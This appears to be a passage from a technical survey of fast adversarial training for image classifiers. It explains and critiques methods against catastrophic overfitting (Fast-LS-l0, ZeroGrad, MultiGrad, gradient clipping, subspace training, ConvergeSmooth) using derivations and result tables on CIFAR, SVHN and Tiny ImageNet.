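Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their CIFAR and SVHN networks and found no hidden collapse in those trained with ELLE. They evaluated their ImageNet networks only with PGD-50-10.

The figures given here for SEAT, ELLE and LAW come from the researchers who designed those methods, while the figures for NuAT come from a competing group. GradAlign has the best independent support at 8/255, where the three other groups measured 42.6% to 44.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.54% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported.

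### Sparse attacks and the weight-space surface

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but can change each of them by any amount. The attacker's budget limits the number of changed pixels, which is measured by the ℓ0 norm. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that single-step training against such attacks performs poorly and is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

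Zhong and colleagues trace the collapse to single-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel a little and only has to decide the direction. A sparse attacker must also choose which pixels to change, and a single-step attack makes that choice from one gradient. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but the attack makes very large ones, so it often picks the wrong pixels. The NeurIPS version of their paper, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), reports that varying the number of pixels the attack can change during training helps somewhat but makes training unstable. They also found that remedies designed for other kinds of perturbation did not solve the problem.

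The attacker's choice of pixels also makes the loss surface less smooth in weight space. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, and the slope of that loss at given weights depends on which perturbation is worst there. Suppose the network has a single weight w and the attacker may change only one of two pixels. Changing the left pixel gives a loss of 1 + w, and changing the right one gives 1 − w, so the worst-case loss is 1 + |w|. Its slope jumps from −1 to +1 as w rises through zero because the attacker switches pixels, even though each separate loss is smooth.

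The same effect appears in a general bound. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for each, and let 𝓛 be the worst-case loss. If the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes at a limited rate, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|_2$$

where A and B are constants of the network. The A term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the B term need not, because the worst perturbation can jump. The size of the possible jump depends on the attack. Two ℓ∞ perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 are at most about 3.5 apart. If a sparse attacker may change 20 pixels, two perturbations that use entirely different pixels can be √120, or about 11, apart. Zhong and colleagues conclude from both theory and measurements that the loss surface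 in ℓ0 training is rougher than in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 training, and that the roughness makes the collapse worse.

They smooth it with soft labels and a trade-off loss. A soft label spreads some of the target probability over other classes instead of giving the correct class all of it. With class probabilities p and target y, the weight gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_i$$

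where fᵢ is the score for class i. Suppose an attacked image leads the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.1 and a wrong class 0.9. With an ordinary label, the absolute values of pᵢ − yᵢ add up to 1.8. A soft label of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for the wrong one reduces the sum to 1.2. The gradient can then be at most two thirds as large as the original limit, which also limits how far it can jump. The benefit depends on where the soft label puts its probability: if the 0.3 went to a third class, the sum would stay at 1.8.

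A trade-off loss mixes the loss on clean images with the worst-case loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\alpha\,\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)$$

The clean part of the loss doesn't depend on the attack, so its slope cannot jump when the worst perturbation changes. The jumps in the adversarial part are multiplied by α. In the two-pixel example, with α = 0.5 and a constant clean loss, the slope would jump from −0.5 to +0.5 instead of from −1 to +1. A small α gives a smoother surface but also less training on attacked images, so smoothness can't be the only goal.

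Zhong and colleagues call the combined method Fast-LS-ℓ0. In their experiments, it overcame catastrophic overfitting and narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step training against sparse attacks. The method has a different aim from the ℓ∞ penalties. It makes the training objective easier to descend, but it doesn't directly make the input gradient a better guide to which pixels the attacker should change.

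## How do ZeroGrad and MultiGrad work, and do they limit weight updates?

Unlike the penalties covered so far, which change the training loss, ZeroGrad and MultiGrad change only the attack. They omit the FGSM step for pixels whose input gradient has an unreliable sign. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) designed both methods in *ZeroGrad* to avoid sudden large changes in the weights, which they suspected of causing catastrophic overfitting. However, neither method limits weight updates directly. Both prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and ZeroGrad did so with almost no extra computation, but there is little evidence that smaller weight updates were the reason.

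### Tiny gradients with unstable signs

FGSM moves every pixel by ε, however small its gradient entry is. If an entry is close to zero, a slight change in the weights can flip its sign, which moves the pixel from one side of the ℓ∞ ball to the other, a distance of 2ε. Golgooni and colleagues proposed that many such jumps change the training images abruptly, causing a large weight update that destroys the network's robustness.

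Suppose an image has four pixels, and one weight update changes its input gradient as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient before the update | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gradient after the update | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| FGSM perturbation before | ε | −ε | ε | ε |
| FGSM perturbation after | ε | −ε | −ε | −ε |

The two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their FGSM perturbations have opposite signs at two of the four pixels, so the cosine similarity between the perturbations is 0. Setting the smaller half of each gradient's entries (by magnitude) to zero makes both perturbations (ε, −ε, 0, 0).

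The proposal would also explain why the collapse happens late in training. Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients with many entries near zero, so more signs could flip as training continues.

The abstract of the journal version, *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, 2023), repeats this account and describes the signs of small gradients as fragile from one epoch to the next. It describes the large weight updates as only a potential cause of the overfitting.

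### ZeroGrad

ZeroGrad adds one operation to FGSM-RS. For each image, the trainer does the following:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball and compute the input gradient there.
2. Find the q-quantile of the absolute values of the gradient entries. With q = 0.35, 35% of the entries are smaller than this threshold.
3. Set those entries to zero.
4. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its entry, and clip the result to the ball.
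5. Update the weights on the attacked image as usual.

Step 3 of the printed pseudocode has a mistake. It compares the gradient itself with the threshold, which would remove every negative entry, however large, so the attack could only raise pixel values. The paper's text uses the absolute value, which must be the intended rule.

The text and the pseudocode also differ on what happens to a pixel whose entry is zero. In the text, such a pixel keeps its original value. In the pseudocode, it stays wherever the random start put it. The perturbation sizes that Golgooni and colleagues measured match the pseudocode. At q = 0.35, the average pixel change was 6.52 brightness steps. If 65% of the pixels moved by 8 and the rest by nothing, the average would be 5.2. A random start moves a pixel by 4 on average, which gives

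$$0.65\times 8+0.35\times 4=6.6$$

and the small remaining difference is what one would expect from keeping pixel values within their valid range. In practice, then, ZeroGrad replaces the least certain part of the attack with random noise.

ZeroGrad uses a step size α of 2ε, the largest useful value, because it can move a pixel to the edge of the ball from any starting point. FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.00% with the same step size in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. Without step 3, ZeroGrad would be identical to FGSM-RS, so the zeroing must be what prevents the collapse.

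Ignoring small gradient entries weakens the attack only slightly. To first order, each ignored entry lowers the attack's effect on the loss by at most ε times the threshold. In the four-pixel example, FGSM raises the linear approximation of the loss by 1.43ε, and ignoring the two small entries reduces the increase to 1.40ε.

### MultiGrad

ZeroGrad discards small gradient entries even when their signs are stable. MultiGrad selects pixels by sign stability instead. It computes the input gradient at N random points in the ball, usually three, and keeps only the pixels for which all N gradients have the same sign. It adds the perturbation to the clean image, so those pixels move by ε from their original values and the others don't change.

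MultiGrad checks whether the sign of a gradient entry changes across nearby images, whereas the hypothesis is about signs that change when the weights change. Golgooni and colleagues assume that the same entries are likely to change sign in both cases. This is plausible for small entries, but they did not test it separately.

An advantage of MultiGrad is that the share of pixels it leaves out can change during training. In a 52-epoch run on CIFAR-10, MultiGrad's average pixel change fell from 7.15 brightness steps in the second epoch to 6.13 in the last. A full FGSM perturbation on CIFAR-10 averages about 7.89 steps, so the share of pixels with inconsistent signs must have grown from about 9% to 22%. This fits the prediction that fragile signs become more common later in training. In the sample images Golgooni and colleagues inspected, most of the pixels with inconsistent signs were in the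 background.

### Does a sign flip imply a large weight update?

Golgooni and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a derivation. It starts from the fact that the FGSM perturbation δᵢ of image xᵢ depends on the weights θ. If training has reached a local minimum of the loss on attacked images, the derivative of that loss should be zero:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial\delta_i}{\partial\theta}\,\nabla_x\ell(x_i+\delta_i)\;+\;\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i+\delta_i)\right)=0$$

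The first term describes how a change in the weights alters the loss by altering the attack. The second describes how the same change alters the loss when the attack stays the same.

The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative there is infinite. If a gradient entry that depends on the weights is exactly zero at the original image but not at the attacked image, the first term is infinite. Golgooni and colleagues reason that the second term must cancel it. Since the second term is the gradient that FGSM training uses to update the weights, they conclude that the network may undergo a huge update as it approaches a local minimum.

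The flaw is that FGSM training never computes the first term. It treats the perturbation as a constant and uses only the second term, so nothing pushes the weights towards values where the two terms cancel. The equation also has no solution at the critical point, because an ordinary weight gradient is finite and can't cancel an infinite term. A loss that jumps can have a minimum at the jump without its derivative being zero there.

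A made-up example with a single weight w meets all the conditions of the derivation without producing a large update. Let u and v be the changes to two pixels, let ε = 1, and let the loss rise by

$$u+wv+uv$$

At the original image, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and w for the second. FGSM always sets u to 1, and sets v to 1 if w is positive and to −1 if w is negative. As w goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the increase in loss caused by the attack jumps from 0.01 to 2.01. But with the attack held fixed, the derivative with respect to w is v, which goes from −1 to 1, so the update changes direction but stays the same size.

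A sign flip can therefore abruptly change the direction of a weight update, and in a deep network it might sometimes change its size too. The derivation does not show that the update has to be large.

If the derivation were right, ZeroGrad should also run into huge updates. When a gradient entry grows from just below the threshold to just above it, its pixel jumps to the edge of the ball, which is another discontinuity. Because the threshold is a quantile, every image usually has entries close to it. The jump is only half as large as a sign flip if the pixel starts from its original value, but the resulting term would still be infinite.

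Golgooni and colleagues point out that GradAlign works against the same problem by making input gradients change smoothly. This is true of large changes, but in the four-pixel example GradAlign's penalty before multiplying by λ would be only 0.001, so it barely discourages the sign flips hypothesized to cause the collapse. GradAlign still prevents the collapse, which suggests that flips among tiny gradient entries are not the whole cause.

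### What happened to the weights

The direct evidence comes from one experiment, in which Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM-RS with a step size of 2ε and plotted how much three convolution kernels changed in each epoch. The changes in all three spiked sharply in the epoch when robustness collapsed.

Three kernels are a tiny part of the network, but Pan compared weights from before and after a collapse and found that the change was spread widely. The eight weight arrays that changed most accounted for 58% of the squared change. Restoring the most-changed arrays to their values from before the collapse raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. The hypothesis predicts that the weights move further during the collapse than at other times, but Pan doesn't report whether they did.

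Measuring once per epoch is also too infrequent to separate cause from effect. With batches of 128 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 training has about 390 weight updates, while robustness fell over about 75 updates in Pan's run. A spike in the total for an epoch could come from one huge update or from many ordinary ones in the same direction. It could also come after the collapse, since a network's weight gradients change greatly when its training images suddenly become easy to classify.

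Golgooni and colleagues published these measurements only for the failed method, not for ZeroGrad or MultiGrad, so it is unknown whether either one makes the weights move less. They also don't explain why a large update would damage robustness in particular. Clipping the weight gradients would test the hypothesis more directly, but they ran only a preliminary version of that experiment.

### What happened to the attack

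The evidence about perturbations is better. Golgooni and colleagues took one batch of images and measured how much its perturbations changed between consecutive epochs. Under FGSM-RS, the change jumped at the collapse. A second run, which ignored the smallest 35% of gradient entries, showed no jump. But it didn't collapse either, so the steady perturbations could be a result of stable training rather than its cause.

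In another test, they compared different attacks on the same FGSM-trained network, one epoch before its collapse and one epoch after. For each attack, they counted the pixels it moved in the opposite direction to PGD-10. The table gives these counts as percentages of all pixels.

| Attack | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.58 | 48.53 |
| ZeroGrad, q = 0.4 | 6.49 | 28.66 |
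| MultiGrad, N = 3 | 11.48 | 12.82 |

None of the attacks used a random start here, so ZeroGrad left 40% of the pixels in place. Subtracting ZeroGrad's figures from FGSM's gives separate error rates for small and large gradient entries. Before the collapse, FGSM moved about 28% of the pixels with small entries the wrong way, compared with 11% of those with large entries. Small entries were therefore less reliable, as the hypothesis requires.

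After the collapse, the error rates were about 50% for small entries and 48% for large ones, both close to chance. The whole gradient, including the part that ZeroGrad keeps, had become useless as a guide to PGD. Unreliable small entries may help start a collapse, but the large entries become unreliable too.

MultiGrad's figure hardly changed, which Golgooni and colleagues interpret as a similarity to PGD that survives the collapse. But chance would give 12.5%, close to the 12.82% they measured. If the signs at three random points were independent coin tosses, all three would agree for a quarter of the pixels, and half of those would disagree with PGD. MultiGrad probably moved far fewer pixels after the collapse and was no better at choosing their direction.

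### Shorter perturbations as another explanation

Setting part of the gradient to zero also makes the perturbation shorter, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that shorter perturbations make the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate. ZeroGrad might work for that reason, regardless of any effect from the gradient signs.

With q = 0.35 and a step of 2ε, 65% of the pixels move by ε and the rest move by a uniformly random amount. The mean squared change is

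$$0.65\,\varepsilon^2+0.35\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\approx 0.77\,\varepsilon^2$$

which gives a length of about 0.88ε√d. FGSM-RS with its recommended step of 1.25ε has almost the same length, 0.89ε√d, yet it scored 45.10% under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.55% for ZeroGrad. Golgooni and colleagues also trained FGSM-RS with a shorter step of ε and got 45.44%. They concluded that their methods do more than shorten the perturbation.

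This is a fair conclusion about the level of robustness at 8/255, where neither version of FGSM-RS collapsed, but it is less informative about what prevents a collapse. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS collapsed with a step of 1.25ε but not with a step of ε, which gives perturbations about 0.82ε√d long. ZeroGrad's perturbations there, with q = 0.45, were nearly the same length (0.84ε√d), so length alone could explain its stability on this dataset.

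Leaving out the same share of pixels at random could separate the two explanations. If training still collapsed, that would mean it matters which entries ZeroGrad removes. The published experiments don't include this control.

### Results at 8/255

Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with two random seeds per method, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 on SVHN. The table shows percentage accuracy against PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack.

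| Dataset | ZeroGrad, PGD | ZeroGrad, AutoAttack | MultiGrad, PGD | MultiGrad, AutoAttack | GradAlign, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.55 | 43.48 | 47.85 | 44.39 | 47.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.08 | 21.15 | 25.31 | 21.62 | 24.52 |
| SVHN | 39.42 | 30.07 | 43.66 | 38.20 | 42.08 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods matched GradAlign under PGD, with similar standard accuracy of between 81% and 82%. MultiGrad also matched it under AutoAttack, where GradAlign scores 44.54%, while ZeroGrad was about a point lower. (In a later benchmark whose scores Pan reproduces, ZeroGrad averaged 45.94% under AutoAttack after 100 epochs.)

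The CIFAR-10 baseline figures match those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, including the standard deviations, so they evidently come from that paper. The comparison is therefore between separate sets of runs, and differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

CIFAR-100 is a more useful test because the GradAlign paper has no CIFAR-100 results to copy. FGSM-RS ended at 0.00% with the recommended step and reached 23.78% with the shorter one. ZeroGrad and MultiGrad did slightly better than both GradAlign and FGSM-RS with the shorter step, though PGD-2 reached 26.72%.

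The SVHN comparison is unfair to GradAlign. Golgooni and colleagues checked robust accuracy on validation images after every epoch and tested the best version of each ZeroGrad and MultiGrad network. The GradAlign figure is again the published one, from networks trained without early stopping. This difference could easily account for MultiGrad's 1.6-point lead. Early stopping mattered more for ZeroGrad, because its accuracy on SVHN fell with every epoch after a certain point.

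ZeroGrad's SVHN score also drops by more than nine points under AutoAttack, almost a quarter of its value, compared with about four points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Golgooni and colleagues present the AutoAttack scores as evidence against gradient masking, which seems reasonable for the two CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, the drop suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples and that the 39.42% score overstates the network's robustness.

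### Training time

ZeroGrad computes no extra gradients, only a threshold for each image. MultiGrad computes four gradients per batch (three for the input and one for the weights), while FGSM-RS computes two (one of each). Golgooni and colleagues timed 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 in half precision on an NVIDIA T4, a modest GPU.

| Method | Minutes | Relative to FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 22.5 | 1.0 |
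| ZeroGrad | 22.6 | 1.0 |
| PGD-2 | 33.8 | 1.5 |
| MultiGrad, not in parallel | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| GradAlign | 87.9 | 3.9 |
| PGD-10 | 124.2 | 5.5 |

ZeroGrad has a strong case because it came close to GradAlign's robustness on CIFAR-10 in about a quarter of the time. MultiGrad is harder to justify on a single processor, since PGD-2 took ten minutes less and had higher PGD accuracy on all three datasets. However, MultiGrad's three gradients don't depend on one another, so several processors can compute them at the same time, unlike PGD's steps. This shortens training time without reducing total computation.

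### Choosing q

ZeroGrad works best with the smallest q that still prevents the collapse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 48.00% with q = 0.3, 47.31% with 0.4 and 45.98% with 0.5. A higher q discards more of the useful gradient entries along with the fragile ones.

But the smallest safe value changes with almost everything else:

| Setting at ε = 8/255 | q used |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 30 or 52 epochs | 0.35 |
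| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 102 epochs | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, 52 epochs | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 30 epochs | 0.45 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, 15 epochs | 0.70 |

Golgooni and colleagues suggest estimating q from the share of pixels that aren't useful for identifying the class. SVHN images are mostly background around a few digits, which would explain the high q for that dataset. The rule can't explain why the same CIFAR-10 images need a higher q in a wider network or a longer run. For wider networks, they speculate that having more filters makes a harmful weight update more likely.

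Longer runs need a higher q, which suggests that a given value may only delay the collapse. The higher q also removes much of the benefit of training for longer. Robust accuracy was 47.79% after 52 epochs with q = 0.35 and 47.21% after 102 epochs with q = 0.45.

MultiGrad needs less tuning. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 47.8% and 48.4% with two to five random points. With three points, it trained for 202 epochs without a collapse and reached 48.98%, compared with 48.06% after 52 epochs. These runs ended soon after the learning rate dropped, to avoid robust overfitting.

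Golgooni and colleagues propose rolling back for users who don't know a safe q in advance. The trainer starts with a low q and saves the weights regularly. When a collapse occurs, the trainer restores the last weights saved before it and resumes with a higher q. Starting with q at 0.25 and switching to 0.45, they completed 100 epochs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that run was 42.27%, about five points below a normal ZeroGrad run. The higher q is probably not the main reason for the shortfall, since q = 0.45 gave 47.21% when used from the start. On CIFAR-100, the network ended at 17.00%, compared with 25.08% in the standard 30-epoch run. Rolling back lets training continue after a collapse, but in these tests it worked much less well than choosing a good q at the start.

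### Failure at larger radii

At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, MultiGrad collapsed with its usual step of ε. Golgooni and colleagues thought a shorter step or a combination with ZeroGrad might help, but did not try either. ZeroGrad avoided collapse only after they reduced its step from 2ε to 1.5ε and raised q to 0.6. It then reached 19.29% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

That is slightly better than FGSM-RS, which reached 16.73% with a step of 0.75ε and collapsed with 0.875ε, but almost ten points below GradAlign's 28.88%. Golgooni and colleagues question whether this radius is a valid test, because changes of that size can alter the true class of some images. Even so, GradAlign and PGD-10 training did much better on the same images.

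Zeroing small gradients helped more with a second attack step. Some PGD-2 training runs collapse at 16/255, but adding ZeroGrad prevented this and brought robust accuracy to about 28%. That is close to GradAlign's score, and based on the timings above, training should take less than half as long as with GradAlign.

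## What happens when weight updates are limited directly?

ZeroGrad and MultiGrad restrict the attack without limiting how the weights change. Other methods act on training more directly, by capping the length of each update, confining the weights to a few directions, limiting changes in the loss, pulling the weights towards earlier values, or penalising weights that grow unusually large. Most of these methods prevented catastrophic overfitting in their designers' tests, some of them at ε = 16/255, but few of the experiments show that the limit itself was responsible. Gradient clipping, the simplest limit, was reliable only when it was tight enough to make the network much less accurate.

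### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any weight gradient g that is longer than a threshold c:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{c}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Clipping the gradient's norm limits the size of an update but keeps its direction. Clipping each entry of the gradient separately can change the direction too. Golgooni and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

If unusually large weight updates cause the collapse, as they suspected, clipping those updates should prevent it. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using FGSM-RS with a step size of 2ε, a setup that collapses without clipping. The table shows percentage accuracy after 30 epochs, averaged over three random seeds.

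| Clipping value | Standard | Robust (PGD-50) | Robust, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.67 ± 0.28 | 35.11 ± 0.04 | 35.16 |
| 0.06 | 69.04 ± 0.56 | 45.48 ± 0.17 | 45.67 |
| 0.10 | 78.23 ± 2.08 | 31.11 ± 22.00 | 48.51 |

The two lower values prevented the collapse in every run, but they slowed learning because clipping shortens useful updates as well as harmful ones. At 0.06, robust accuracy was only two points below ZeroGrad's, but standard accuracy was 69%, compared with 82% for ZeroGrad. At 0.02, the network classified fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

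With a clipping value of 0.10, the best run was more robust than the average ZeroGrad or MultiGrad run. But the average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 48.5% and 45% robust accuracy and a third that collapsed to zero. This threshold therefore let the model learn well but was too loose to prevent collapse reliably.

The failed run is evidence against the simplest form of the large-update hypothesis. Training collapsed even though clipping kept every gradient within the threshold, so the collapse did not require a single very large gradient.

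The stable runs also provide little support for the hypothesis. Tight clipping acts much like a lower learning rate, which might only postpone the collapse until after the 30th epoch. Comparing clipped runs with unclipped ones that have the same average update length would show whether shortening the largest updates in particular helps. Clipping takes almost no extra time, and Golgooni and colleagues think a more complex clipping rule might combine stability with competitive accuracy.

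### Training in a subspace

*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) limited the direction of the updates instead of their size. Li, Wu and colleagues started from the weight gradients of individual images. A training step uses the average of these gradients over a batch, which can be short even when each gradient is long. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have length 1, but their average is zero.

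During FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured the average length of the individual gradients on a fixed batch of 256 images. It stayed almost constant until epoch 64, then rose abruptly as robust accuracy fell to zero. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before that epoch kept the gradients shorter for a while and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. Clipping could have delayed the collapse in the same way.

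Their method, Sub-AT, trains the network twice. The first run supplies a small set of directions, and the second may move the weights only along those directions. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS, it works as follows:

1. Train normally and save the weights twice per epoch for 65 epochs. Together with the initial weights, this gives 131 copies.
2. Subtract the average copy from each one and place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix W.
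3. Find the 80 directions along which the copies vary most. The full weight space has about eleven million dimensions, so the trainer instead computes the eigenvectors vᵢ of the much smaller 131 × 131 matrix WᵀW. Each becomes a direction in weight space through uᵢ = Wvᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ² is the eigenvalue.
4. Put these directions into a matrix P and return the network to its initial weights.
5. Train again, projecting each weight gradient g onto the chosen directions:

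$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,P\,(P^{\top}g)$$

Here α is the learning rate. The vector Pᵀg contains 80 numbers, each measuring how far the gradient points along one direction, and multiplying by P turns them into an update for all the weights.

Projection removes the part of a gradient that lies outside the allowed directions, but it doesn't cap the size of an update. Suppose a network has three weights and the only allowed direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projection turns a gradient of (1, 0, 5) into (0.36, 0.48, 0), removing the large third entry. A gradient of (6, 8, 0) already points in the allowed direction, so it keeps its full length of 10. Li and colleagues even use a constant learning rate of 1 in the second run, ten times the initial rate in the first.

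The saved copies must come from before the collapse. The run that Li and colleagues plotted collapsed in epoch 64, which leaves little margin. They note that the timing varies slightly between runs, so a user would need to monitor the first run with a multi-step attack.

### How well subspace training works

The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. All attacks use a radius of 8/255, even when the training radius is larger. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

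| Training method | Training radius | PGD-50, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 0.00 | 37.55 | 0.00 | 1.6 |
| FGSM-RS with Sub-AT | 8/255 | 47.88 | 44.20 | 43.89 | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS with Sub-AT | 12/255 | 49.64 | 45.84 | 45.40 | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS with Sub-AT | 16/255 | 51.22 | 46.11 | 46.03 | 1.0 |
| PGD-10 | 8/255 | 42.51 | 47.29 | 41.08 | 7.0 |

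Sub-AT prevented the collapse, even at training radii where FGSM-RS normally fails. At the end of training, it was also more robust than PGD-10, but mainly because PGD-10 had lost six points to robust overfitting. Under AutoAttack, PGD-10's best checkpoint was still 1.2 points ahead of the best Sub-AT result.

Sub-AT also worked on other data and with other training methods. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50, while Sub-AT reached 24.55%. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign with λ = 0.2 collapsed in a 200-epoch run, as it did in the tests of ELLE, but training in a subspace taken from that run ended at 48.40%.

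On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, FGSM-RS collapsed in epoch 17, so Li and colleagues could use only 16 epochs to find the subspace. Sub-AT still reached 18.79% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint with a training radius of 16/255. PGD-10 training reached 19.84% but took about twelve times as long.

The hour that Sub-AT takes on CIFAR-10 includes the first run, and it looks short partly because the ordinary FGSM-RS run it is compared with lasts 200 epochs. Sub-AT uses 105 epochs in total, 65 for sampling and 40 for subspace training. In the GradAlign experiments, FGSM-RS reached similar robustness in 30 epochs without collapsing. Computing the subspace takes little time, but storing 80 directions for 11 million weights requires 880 million numbers, or about 3.5 gigabytes in single precision.

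### Why might the subspace help?

Li and colleagues think Sub-AT works by keeping the gradients of individual images small. Those gradients did stay small during Sub-AT, but they also stay small in ordinary training until it collapses. Small gradients could therefore result from avoiding the collapse rather than prevent it.

The experiments also don't show whether the protection comes from using few directions or from the particular directions chosen. Changing the number from 50 to 100 changed the best robust accuracy by less than one point, so the exact number is not critical. Li and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. An even better control would be a subspace of the same size built from copies that include the collapse. If training in that subspace failed, the protection would have to come from the choice of directions.

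One of their results already suggests that the choice of subspace matters. A network trained with FGSM-RS at a radius of 16/255, in a subspace taken from PGD-10 training, reached 49.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points more than in the subspace from FGSM-RS. The PGD-10 subspace had 120 directions instead of 80, but the number of directions mattered little in the earlier test, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This version takes 3.9 hours because the first run needs 100 epochs of PGD-10 training.

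### Limiting the change in loss

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, looked for warning signs in the training loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with FGSM-RS, GradAlign and FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a running average of the perturbations found in earlier epochs. All three methods collapsed, and when they did, the loss on attacked images dropped sharply while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. Robust training sometimes restarted after a period of irregular losses.

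They concluded that training would stay robust if the loss changed smoothly. Their method, ConvergeSmooth, therefore penalises a batch whose loss is too far from the previous epoch's average. Let u_B be the average clean loss on the current batch and u_{t−1} the average clean loss over the previous epoch, with primes marking the same quantities for attacked images. The penalty is

$$w_1\,\big|u'_B-u'_{t-1}\big|+w_2\,\big|u_B-u_{t-1}\big| \qquad\text{if } \big|u_B-u_{t-1}\big|>\gamma_t$$

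and zero otherwise. The allowed difference γ_t depends on how fast the clean loss has been changing:

$$\gamma_t=\min\!\Big(\max\big(|u_{t-1}-u_{t-2}|,\;\gamma_{\min}\big),\;\gamma_{\max}\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, γ_min is 0.02 and γ_max is 0.03. Suppose the average clean loss fell from 1.05 to 1.00 between the last two epochs. That change of 0.05 exceeds the maximum, so γ_t is capped at 0.03. A batch with a clean loss of 1.02 gets no penalty, while one with a clean loss of 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.10w₂ plus the term for attacked images. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that applies the rule to each image separately.

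ConvergeSmooth does not limit the size or direction of weight updates, so the weights can move a long way without a penalty if the loss stays within the allowed range. This would be a serious gap if Pan is right that the harmful drift barely changes the training loss. Zhao and colleagues did see a sharp drop in the loss on attacked images, but they trained at 16/255, while Pan studied plain FGSM at 8/255.

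### Weight centralisation

Zhao and colleagues' second method, weight centralisation, acts on the weights themselves. It adds a penalty on their distance from the average of earlier weights:

$$w_3\,\Big\|\theta_t-\frac{1}{|\phi|}\sum_{j\in\phi}\theta_j\Big\|_2$$

The set φ contains weights from earlier in training. The rationale for limiting weight updates is that if the weights don't change, the loss can't change either. The loss can stay the same even when the weights change, so limiting the weights is a stricter requirement than a smooth loss.

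The penalty only softly limits where the weights go. Because the distance is not squared, the penalty's gradient has length w₃ however far the weights have moved. At the recommended value of 0.1, a longer opposing gradient from the training loss can still push the weights away. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell at w₃ = 0.2, and Pan reports that a constant pull towards averaged weights destroys training at moderate strength.

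### Results at 16/255

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the best checkpoints from three runs of each method. Even methods that later collapsed can therefore have fairly good scores.

| Training method | Standard | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50.12 | 20.43 | 14.84 | 67 |
| FGSM-RS with weight centralisation | 70.66 | 24.75 | 17.14 | 71 |
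| FGSM-RS with ConvergeSmooth | 65.42 | 27.85 | 19.43 | 75 |
| GradAlign | 58.17 | 24.99 | 17.02 | 135 |
| FGSM-MEP | 53.32 | 26.56 | 18.98 | 92 |
| FGSM-MEP with ConvergeSmooth | 63.84 | 32.95 | 23.68 | 101 |
| PGD training | 65.30 | 33.92 | 26.29 | 370 |

Both methods improved FGSM-RS, and Zhao and colleagues report that the final ConvergeSmooth networks were only slightly less robust than the best checkpoints. FGSM-MEP with ConvergeSmooth took little more than a quarter of the time of PGD training, and its accuracy was within one point of PGD training's under PGD-50 and within three points under AutoAttack.

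The version that penalises individual images looks less reliable. Combined with FGSM-MEP, it scored 32.72% under PGD-50 but only 17.74% under AutoAttack. The 15-point gap suggests gradient masking.

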